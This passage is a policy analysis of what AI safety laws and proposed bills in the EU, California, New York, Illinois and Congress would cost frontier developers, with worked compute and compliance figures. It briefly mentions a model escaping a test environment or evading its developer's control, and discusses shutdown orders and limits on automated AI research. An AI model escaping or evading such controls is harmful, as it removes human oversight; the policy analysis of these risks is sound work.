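The estimate of GPT-4's compliance cost comes from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which deals with general-purpose models directly. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, published it during the final negotiations over the Act and used it to argue for stricter rules. The analysis assumed that a developer training a model with 10^24 FLOP would need five extra staff for three months to test it, and that each tenfold increase in compute would lengthen the work by a third. It added a fee for outside evaluators and a fixed sum for documentation and quality management. That sum came largely from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which had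 priced the same kinds of work for high-risk AI systems.

| Training compute | Internal tests | Outside tests | Documentation and quality management | Total | Share of investment in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

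These figures are based on the European Parliament's June 2023 draft, which differs from the law that passed. They exclude the cost of protecting the model's weights, logging incidents, checking that a crawler respects copyright reservations, and any delay to a training run. The estimates for the work they do cover are probably high, because The Future Society used San Francisco salaries and assumed that the model would fail its first outside evaluation.

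The percentages are less reliable than the sums, and their headline range can understate the burden on a small company. The Future Society counted the full price of the chips as part of the investment, although a developer would keep them for later models. It also assumed staff costs of €41.4 million, half of what OpenAI spent on staff in 2022, for models of every size. At 10^24 FLOP, those staff costs make up two-thirds of the investment. With a tenth of the staff costs, a developer would have invested about €23 million instead of €61 million, and compliance would take about 3.4% of the investment instead of 1.3%.

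### Estimates for the state laws

The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) estimated SB 53's costs to the state but not to developers. It expected the bill to cost the Department of Justice $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. Planning a public computing cluster, another part of the bill, would cost about $2.5 million. These estimates are for the July 2025 version of the bill, which lawmakers later narrowed.

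The New York and Illinois statutes don't specify how much each large frontier developer must pay towards running costs. If one state spent $2 million a year, as California's Department of Justice expected to, and five companies split the bill equally, each would pay $400,000. Smaller developers pay nothing towards these costs.

In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, a 2025 opinion article for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, Will Rinehart asked several leading chatbots to read New York's RAISE Act and estimate the hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates were 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*, which covers other AI rules, uses a software developer's rate of $91.14 an hour. At that rate, compliance would cost $98,000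 to $256,000 in the first year and $26,000 to $146,000 in each later year.

This is weak evidence because nobody checked the chatbots' answers against a company's records, and a lawyer charges several times a programmer's rate. New York has also rewritten the law since then. The version the chatbots read required outside audits and five years of testing records from every covered developer, while the final version requires no audits and little from developers with less than $500 million in revenue. Rinehart takes the wide range as a sign of how unpredictable the cost would be.

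None of these estimates includes the cost of changes to training itself, such as starting late, moving to another cluster or training on less text. There is no good general figure for those costs, so a developer has to work them out for its own run.

### Pricing the example run

Pre-training the example model takes 7.2 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the price assumed earlier for idle chips, renting the chips costs $14.4 million. Real prices vary with the chip, the supplier and the length of the contract, so the table also shows the cost at $4. As a rough check, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that a run of 10^26 operations costs about $100 million, compared with $160 million under the example's assumptions at $2 per chip-hour.

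Suppose compliance costs the developer a fixed $1 million, an illustrative figure close to The Future Society's total for a model at 10^25.

| | Example run | Run ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 7.2 million | 72 million |
| Rent at $2 per chip-hour | $14.4 million | $144 million |
| $1 million as a share of that rent | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| Rent at $4 per chip-hour | $28.8 million | $288 million |
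| $1 million as a share of that rent | 3.5% | 0.35% |

The larger run would use about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in pre-training, so its developer would have the same EU duties as the example developer. If the cost of compliance were fixed, the relative cost would be a tenth as high. In practice the cost would rise somewhat, because a more capable model needs more testing. The Future Society's total rises by 44% between 10^25 and 10^26. If the larger developer paid $1.44 million, its share would be 1%, compared with 6.9% for the example developer.

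Rent is only part of a model's cost. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, puts chips at roughly half to two-thirds of development cost and research staff at a quarter to half. If the $14.4 million covers all the chip costs, the whole model costs between $22 million and $29 million, and compliance adds 3.5% to 4.6% to that. The developer would also have spent money on trial runs and post-training, which lowers compliance's share further.

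Below 10^25 FLOP, both training and compliance cost less. Developer A from the earlier comparison used 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which takes about 400,000 chip-hours and costs $800,000 to rent. A has only the EU's basic duties, so it would not face a $1 million compliance bill, which would exceed the cost of the run. If A meets those duties for $50,000 (an invented sum) in engineers' time and legal advice, it pays about 6% on top of its rent, close to the example developer's share.

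Delay can cost much more than any of this. Leaving the example developer's chips idle for two and a half days costs $1 million, and the three-week stop described earlier would cost eight times the compliance budget. A large company can usually give idle chips other work, such as running experiments or serving customers. A smaller one that has rented a cluster for a single run has fewer other uses for it, so the same stop wastes more of its money.

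Staff time is the other large expense. At 10^25 FLOP, The Future Society's extra testing team is five people for four months, as many people as did all the training work on the German-English model described earlier. The testing would take almost 6% of a year's staff time at a company of 30 people and 0.06% at a company of 3,000.

### Relief for smaller developers

In the preamble to the AI Act, EU lawmakers asked for simplified ways for small companies and start-ups to comply without excessive cost. The simplifications for general-purpose models mostly shorten documents. A company in the EU's smaller size classes can list fewer web domains, write a less detailed model report, give responsibility for risk to an existing manager and ask the AI Office for help in finding outside evaluators. It still has to run the tests, secure the weights and meet the same deadlines as larger companies.

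Signing the Code may save money for a company of any size. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that EU officials promise signatories simpler compliance, more legal certainty and possibly lower administrative costs. A company that doesn't sign must defend its own method of compliance to the AI Office, which is harder without in-house lawyers.

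The American relief goes much further. To meet opponents' concerns about SB 53, California lawmakers raised the revenue threshold, dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and let developers below the threshold publish a shorter transparency report (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

The Illinois General Assembly adopted a similar division. A smaller frontier developer there must not punish safety staff for reporting dangers, and must tell them about their rights, for example with a permanent notice at work or a yearly letter. Only large frontier developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

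| Compute used for a smaller developer's model | Duties in the EU | Duties in California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP or less | Normally none | None |
| Above 10^23, up to 10^25 | Basic duties | None |
| Above 10^25, up to 10^26 | Basic duties and systemic-risk duties | None |
| Above 10^26 | Basic duties and systemic-risk duties | Short report at release, incident reports and no misleading claims about catastrophic risk; protection for staff who report dangers in California and Illinois |

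A smaller developer that sells in both the United States and the EU will therefore spend nearly all its compliance budget on the EU's rules. The amending bill that the New York State Senate (2026) received in January exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities from the law.

New York and Illinois may also save developers from reporting the same incident under several sets of rules. Each state can designate federal incident-reporting rules for developers to follow instead of its own, if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict. Developers would still have to send New York copies of their reports. Illinois could designate only federal rules that also require large developers to undergo independent audits.

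### Who signed the Code of Practice

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code in August 2025. Many of the 21 full signatories on a later European Commission list are smaller companies, including Mistral, Pleias and LINAGORA from France, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn and Almawave from Italy, and Cohere from Canada.

An earlier copy of the European Commission's list has 28 names. The later copy omits eight little-known companies, such as Accexible and Lawise, and adds one new name. Those eight may have had no model that the Code covers, but the Commission's page does not explain the change.

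The best-known refusal to sign the Code came from a very large company, Meta, which thought the Code restricted innovation and said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, after objecting that the copyright rules went too far, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. No Chinese developer is on the list of signatories, including DeepSeek and Z.ai, although a missing signature is not necessarily a refusal.

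Meta did sign a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, as did Mistral. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports more than 180 signatories to that code, and the European Commission describes about half of them as small and recent companies. Smaller firms seem willing to sign when the commitments are narrow.

The list of companies that have signed the Code of Practice reveals less about cost than it may seem to, because the safety chapter applies to so few of them. If a company like Pleias has no model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, it can sign that chapter without running any extra tests. Its signature shows that it accepts the rules on documentation and copyright. Mistral is the most useful case because it is the only one of the three start-ups on Epoch AI's list that has signed.

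### Mistral's position

Mistral has separate duties for its old and new models. Before the August 2027 deadline for its two 2024 models, it could document them, contest their systemic-risk status or retire them. Retiring them would probably be cheapest, since a company gains little from testing a three-year-old model that few customers still use.

A new model has to comply from the start. Suppose Mistral plans to train one with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is Epoch's estimate for Mistral Large 2. On the example's assumptions, the run takes 16.8 million chip-hours, which cost $33.6 million to rent, so a $1 million compliance bill adds about 3% to that cost.

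Mistral would handle the notice, the safety framework and the checkpoint tests alongside training, as the example developer did. If outside evaluators start early, most of their work overlaps with post-training. Mistral may spend less on security than the leading companies, because its model may be weak enough to qualify for the Code's exemption.

The EU's relief for small firms probably won't help much. Mistral, the start-up with the most at stake in Europe, has raised well over a billion euros, which most likely puts its balance sheet above the limit for a small or medium-sized company. It may therefore have to write the same full-length reports as Google. The American laws don't affect this example because the run would use only about a fifth of their compute threshold.

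None of these duties forces Mistral to change the size, method or start date of its training run, unless a test reveals an unacceptable risk or a supplier cannot meet the security rules in time. Its largest new costs would be paying the people who design the tests and the evaluators who repeat them.

In November 2026, Mistral also joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety, a voluntary initiative of President Macron. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, while the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak. Mistral can switch off a model on its own servers but not copies that other people have downloaded, so the promise means less for a company that publishes weights.

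### Whether developers have changed their plans

The best-documented changes of plan involve large companies, and none was a response to a compute threshold. Anthropic voluntarily delayed its pre-training in 2026. Meta announced in 2024 that it would not release a new image-capable Llama model in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. That dispute was mostly about data protection law, and Meta withheld the model without changing how it was trained.

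For smaller developers, most of the argument rests on predictions. *Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that high compliance costs tempt companies to avoid the Act's requirements while obeying its wording. An obvious way to do this is to plan a training run just below a threshold. The example developer has an incentive to do so, since it could skip its synthetic text, finish at 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP and save most of the $1 million, but that does not show that any developer has done this.

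Training a model with compute just under a legal threshold does not prove that its developer limited the run to avoid the law. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B falls just under the EU's threshold, but it came out in 2024, before the EU's duties began, and a limited budget would explain its size equally well. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations, which Kaplan attributes to better algorithms. To show that a law shrank a run, researchers would need the developer's plan from before it considered the law, the plan it followed, and its reasons for the change. Companies rarely publish any of these.

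It is too early to expect much evidence of how these laws affect smaller developers. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws have yet to take effect. The most serious effect would be to deter a start-up from ever beginning a large training run, which would be especially hard to detect because there would be no run to observe. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that the laws have had no effect.

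### Do fixed costs protect the largest companies?

Opponents of compute thresholds, including David Sacks, argue that fixed costs help rich companies keep smaller ones out. They are right that a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A $1 million bill is 1.7% of yearly revenue for developer B, which earns $60 million, and 0.03% for developer D, which earns $3 billion. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, judged the most demanding requirements mostly feasible for big companies, which leaves open how small ones would manage.

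Defenders of the rules reply that few smaller firms are affected. In February 2025, fewer than ten developers seemed to have trained a model above 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. Training costs keep out far more companies than compliance costs do. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that the training programme for each leading model of 2026 costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and cites projections of one to three billion per model for late 2027. A start-up that can raise $300 million for a model will not usually abandon it because compliance adds another million.

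They also reply that companies already do most of the work. Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who wrote the RAISE Act, said that it would not require many changes from what the vast majority of AI companies were doing. New York's lawmakers claimed less in the amending bill, finding that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. That claim is safer, and it implies that the law costs little for companies that already have safety teams, but a company without a safety team still has to build one.

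These arguments are weak against the American state laws, because a smaller developer above 10^26 operations has little to do beyond publishing a one-page report and reporting serious incidents. They are much stronger against the EU's rules for models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Under those rules, a company with modest revenue has nearly the same duties as the largest in the world, and the main relief it gets is shorter forms.

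The EU problem gets worse over time because the threshold is fixed while the price of computation falls. Suppose the rent for a given amount of training falls by 30% a year (an invented rate). In two years the example run would cost $7.1 million instead of $14.4 million, and many more small companies could afford it. The same $1 million would then add 14% to the rent instead of 7%. The cost of the leading companies' final training runs, however, has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. At that pace, a $144 million run becomes a $1.8 billion run in two years, and $1 million adds less than 0.1%.

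## Proposed laws that would reach into training itself

Since 2024, lawmakers in California and in Congress have proposed rules that could force a company to stop a training run or make it smaller. Such an order is harder to budget for than a million dollars of compliance work. The proposals are bills, drafts and recommendations. None is law, and California's governor vetoed the earliest.

### SB 1047, which applied before training began

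The California Legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It had no revenue test, so a start-up that raised the money for such a run would have had the same duties as Google.

Before starting the run, the developer had to protect the model from theft, write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping training and switching off every copy under its control. The bill also placed duties on auditors and companies that supply computing power, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the Washington think tank CSIS.

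All these duties would have had to be met before training began. Under the EU's Code, the example developer starts pre-training on 22 March and can approve its safety framework as late as 12 April. With the same start date, a company covered by SB 1047 would have needed its protocol, security and shutdown procedure in place by 22 March. The protocol is paperwork, but the security might require rebuilding part of the company's systems. If that work were late, the company would have to delay the start of training, which would change the run.

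The case for acting this early is that a thief can steal a checkpoint, and a model can escape a test environment, long before release. Critics feared that the bill would stifle innovation and crush open-source AI, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. Governor Gavin Newsom called it "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public". In his veto message, he objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, sets no conditions that developers must meet before starting a training run.

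### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would create an AI security office in the Commerce Department, which would license private organisations to assess the largest companies. Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer bills and finds it the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

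The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It sorts them by their finances over the previous three years:

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report safety incidents |
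| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also have a licensed organisation assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

Some developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue therefore fall into the middle tier. If developer C from the earlier comparison kept its present $300 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in research spending for three years, it would have to meet the framework and yearly audit requirements, which state law does not impose on it. Developer D, with $9 billion in revenue and $6 billion in spending, would be in the same tier. Developer B trains below 10^26 and would have no duties.

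The sponsors' announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), presents the bill as sparing start-ups. The bill would spare most of them, but not one that has spent a billion dollars of investors' money on AI.

The new office could raise the compute and money thresholds but not lower them. If developers keep getting more capable models from less compute, as Anthropic did in 2026, the office could not bring those models under the law.

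The bill would not ordinarily change training. A large developer's framework would have to explain how test results affect its decisions to release a model or use it internally. The company could write the framework and undergo the audit while a training run continued, so these duties would only add paperwork and steps.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes emergency orders that the Commerce Secretary could issue before a hearing. The Secretary would then have to defend the order at an expedited hearing and would bear the burden of proof. After that, the developer could go to court. Fines would reach $10 million a day. According to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, such an order could suspend training as well as deployment.

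Suppose C is ordered to suspend training partway through pre-training on 81,920 rented chips, ten times as many as in the example developer's cluster. At $2 per chip-hour, the idle chips would cost about $3.9 million a day. At the example run's efficiency, C's run would take 120 million chip-hours and cost $240 million in rent, so a 30-day suspension would increase the rent by about half. Defying the order could cost two and a half times as much per day as obeying it.

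Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for relying on licensed verifiers instead of writing technical standards into statute, where they would soon be outdated. The LessWrong post questions whether the office could handle its workload. The office would have 180 days to write rules on frameworks, verifiers and model changes, and would also have to license the verifiers, read incident reports, collect fees and advise on emergency orders.

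### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has circulated its own draft, the AEGIS Act, in Congress, and Politico obtained a copy in October 2026. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on outside evaluators, but the evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department, and the companies could pay them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

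The main difference from the FRONTIER Act is that a developer could continue as before while a judge decided, whereas a FRONTIER order would stop it first. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case against the model. The court would give no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

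An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represents the proposals in the company's Advanced AI Framework. If the draft also uses the framework's size test, it does not cover developers B and C. For the developers it does cover, the evaluations are an added step. A court order against a release would change the timetable, which means rebuilding part of the programme, but training could continue.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving a model on the market. Hashim argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, because it would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending one over catastrophic risk. For a developer, the same features mean fewer sudden stops and a neutral judge. Hashim does consider the draft's provisions on company security and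 automated AI research better than FRONTIER's. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the section on state law.

### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system, in which advanced models need approval before release and independent organisations do the testing. They do not give a compute or revenue threshold, so whether C needs a licence depends on how the bill defines an advanced model.

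Approval would come at the end of a training run. It would not affect the size or method of pre-training but could change everything that follows. Suppose C has finished post-training and expects the new model to double its $100 million in annual sales. Each month of waiting would cost it about $8 million in revenue, plus the salaries of staff preparing the launch. Large companies could more easily keep selling an older model while they waited.

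An approval requirement could cause more trouble for updates than for the first release. If each version built on one pre-trained base needed its own approval, a company would have good reason to combine its improvements into one large update every few months, which would also delay safety fixes. A shorter process for minor changes, like the one in the EU Code, would solve much of this problem. Approval makes most sense for models with published weights, because nobody can recall them.

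Other lawmakers have proposed similar gates. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers above a compute threshold to submit models to the Energy Department for testing before release (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The broadest proposal, Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework, is not yet a bill and would require a federal charter to operate as an AI company. Firms worth less than $1 billion would apply to a new authority, and larger ones would need Congress's approval (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). The framework does not define an AI company, so a five-person team might need a charter before its first training run.

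### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026, and a discussion draft followed. Maloy is the bill's only Republican sponsor. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would apply to frontier models and "frontier labs", but the announcement gives no compute or revenue figure. A definition like California's would cover C but not B.

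Hashim and colleagues call this bill the strongest of the three in Congress. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models against government standards before any internal or external deployment. The Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

Requiring tests before internal use would affect training more directly than a release licence does. Companies often use a new model for their own coding and experiments as soon as they finish it, or earlier. Under the draft, the model would have to pass testing first. The wait might be a few days if evaluators were already on site testing checkpoints. It might be weeks if they saw only the finished model, and research on the next model would continue with the old one in the meantime. Either way, the company would have to reorganize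 part of its development programme to give outsiders access to restricted machines and assign engineers to help them.

Unlike the other two bills, the draft also addresses the pace of development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs they use to develop frontier models. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

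Suppose a developer last trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and plans to use 8 × 10^26 for the next one a year later. If an input limit allowed its compute to double each year, the developer would have to halve the planned run or wait another year. Either choice would change the run, and no other duty in these bills would routinely set a run's size.

However, such a limit could fail if it counted only pre-training, because D could use the spare chips for reinforcement learning and still make its models considerably more capable, as OpenAI did between GPT-4o and o3.

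A capability limit would cover capability gains from any source, but a developer cannot know a model's final score before training it. D might reach the limit halfway through reinforcement learning and have to stop. CAISI would also need a score that every company accepted and that none could lower on purpose.

Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models. If Congress passed the draft on 1 July 2027, the limits could not begin before January 2029.

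### California's November report

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which California's Government Operations Agency published on 16 November, recommends state standards that apply throughout a model's creation, with independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests, assess developers continuously and give the state their unredacted findings. The state might assign verifiers so that companies no longer choose their own. According to CalMatters, a METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are now under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

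Accounts differ on which developers the proposal would cover. UA.News refers to major developers of advanced models, while the governor's announcement, as carried in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), refers to standards that "all AI companies must follow". The Legislature would have to choose. If it kept the test in SB 53, developers with revenue below $500 million would probably be exempt from outside verification. If it took the announcement literally, a firm like developer A would have to pay for outside testing of a run that costs less than a million dollars.

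Continuous assessment seems to add a step alongside training, since verifiers could test copies of checkpoints, as the EU Code's signatories do. But if the standards required a verifier to sign off before the next stage could begin, every sign-off could interrupt the run.

The report's best-known proposal would let officials order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order when the danger passed.

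Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic news report, adds that companies would have to prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers. The procedures would include stopping training runs, disabling autonomous agents and cutting off access, and independent technicians would test them regularly. The company would be expected to act first, and the state would step in if the company could not or would not.

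Stopping a training run is relatively simple because the developer can resume it from a checkpoint. Preparing and rehearsing the procedure adds a step for the developer, and an actual order to stop would change the run. The report acknowledges that copies on other people's servers are much harder to stop.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in Congress in July, is narrower. It would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. It covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The systems must also be on offer to third parties, so the bill does not cover unreleased models. It also excludes incidents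 during structured testing. The break-in at Hugging Face that prompted the bill involved an unreleased model in a test.

Its cost test also differs from a compute threshold because the size of the runs it covers depends on chip prices. At $2 per chip-hour and the example run's efficiency, $100 million buys about 6 × 10^25 operations. If prices halved, the same amount would buy 1.2 × 10^26, and the law would no longer cover runs between the two figures.

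### Waiting periods, compute caps and a ban

Several proposals concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do most of the work of building their successors. Under the California report's proposal, developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could limit that amount.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 30,000 of them for AI agents that design and run experiments. A 10% cap on that use would make it move 20,000 chips to something else, such as serving customers, safety work or experiments that people run. Its current pre-training run would continue unchanged, but the recipe for the next one would take longer to develop, and the company would need more human researchers to keep up its pace. The company would therefore have to rebuild part of its development process, and the cap would also change a training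 run if it delayed the start of the next one.

The cap would be hard to define. An engineer who asks a model to write one test program is using a tool, and an agent that runs a thousand experiments overnight is doing research, but much of the work falls between these cases. Logs of chip use would record which program ran, but not whether a person or a model thought of it. Companies could therefore relabel some of their work, and the state would need verifiers inside the company to notice.

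Dario Amodei suggested a different method in an outline for legislation on 30 November 2026. After finishing a powerful new model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop more advanced ones (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)). Anthropic's own trial lasts 14 days.

If the company finished a new model every 120 days, its researchers would have to use the previous model for the first 90 of those days and could use the newest for only the last 30. They would rearrange their schedule, which would change part of the development process. If the company had planned to train the next model on text that the newest one wrote, the wait would also change the training run.

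Amodei's outline goes further than the bill his company circulated six weeks earlier. It includes risk assessments before a company trains or internally deploys an advanced model, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a power to block training when a model's abilities pass set limits without matching safeguards (InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026)). The assessment would add a step that developers must complete before a training run starts, much like SB 1047's protocol, whereas a block would change the run itself.

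Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to permanently ban the development or deployment of superintelligence, which their summary defines as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate people (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)). The definition depends on ability, so it could cover a company of any size. A developer would have to judge before a training run whether the resulting model might qualify, and current models already exceed people at many tasks. Without a more exact test, a cautious company might cancel runs that the sponsors did not mean to forbid.

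### How far each proposal reaches

| Proposal | Are smaller developers covered? | Stage it affects | Furthest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, if they could afford the run | Start of pre-training | Changed run if protections were late |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Yes, above 10^26; more duties for big spenders | Internal use and release; any stage in an emergency | Changed run, but only under an emergency order |
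| Anthropic's draft | Probably not | Release and use | Rebuilt part if a court blocks release |
| MONITOR Act | Depends on its definition of an advanced model | Release | Rebuilt part |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Depends on its definition of a frontier developer | Internal use, release, and the size or pace of runs | Changed run |
| California report | Depends on the Legislature | Every stage | Changed run under a shutdown order, or if a cap delays the next run |
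| AI Kill Switch Act | No | After release | Added step before an order; a rebuilt part if an order disrupts operations |
| Amodei's outline | Not specified | Start of training, and research after it | Changed run |
| Superintelligence ban | Yes | Whether a run happens | Changed run |

### Delay, competition and feasibility

President Trump dismissed calls for strong rules in September, writing that AI leaders were asking for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Anthropic's six-week delay is the closest thing to a test of that claim, and the company's other work continued. But a company can plan for a pause it chooses. An emergency order would come without warning, which would be hardest on a smaller developer with one rented cluster.

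Trump argues that strict rules would help China catch up. If an American company must wait while a Chinese one need not, the United States will lose some of its lead. In cyber ability, closed models lead the best open-weight ones, many of them Chinese, by six or seven months. A 60- to 90-day wait would use up roughly a third to a half of that lead if it turned entirely into delay. The actual loss should be smaller, because the company could still sell the new model and research could continue with the previous one, but it could recur with each generation. Amodei's answer is to stop chip exports to China and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres, which would give American developers time to be careful. His case for slower training therefore depends partly on policies that no safety bill controls.

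Trade groups prefer one national set of AI rules to different rules in each state. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is weak evidence about the effect of rules for a handful of very large training runs. Trahan's revised bill and the SAFE and MONITOR bills would all leave stronger state laws in place, so a developer could face federal evaluators and California's verifiers during the same run.

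Supporters reply that voluntary promises are too easy to break. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump in September that relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety auditors (AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)). Amodei welcomed it but argued that one company breaking its word would be enough to endanger the public. Casar and other critics think even a slowdown is too weak. Amodei calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

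Even people who want these rules disagree about timing. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, thinks full recursive self-improvement could become possible by the summer of 2027 and that limits need to be in place within about nine months. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, he therefore puts more hope in the state than in Congress, where a bill would have to survive a presidential veto. He adds that the companies could not escape the rules by moving their researchers out of California in a few months. House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that AI legislation cannot be rushed. Rushing is risky because a badly drawn cap on compute could stop harmless research and still allow the risky kind.

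California's legislators return on 7 December and can then introduce bills based on the report. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but they would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.
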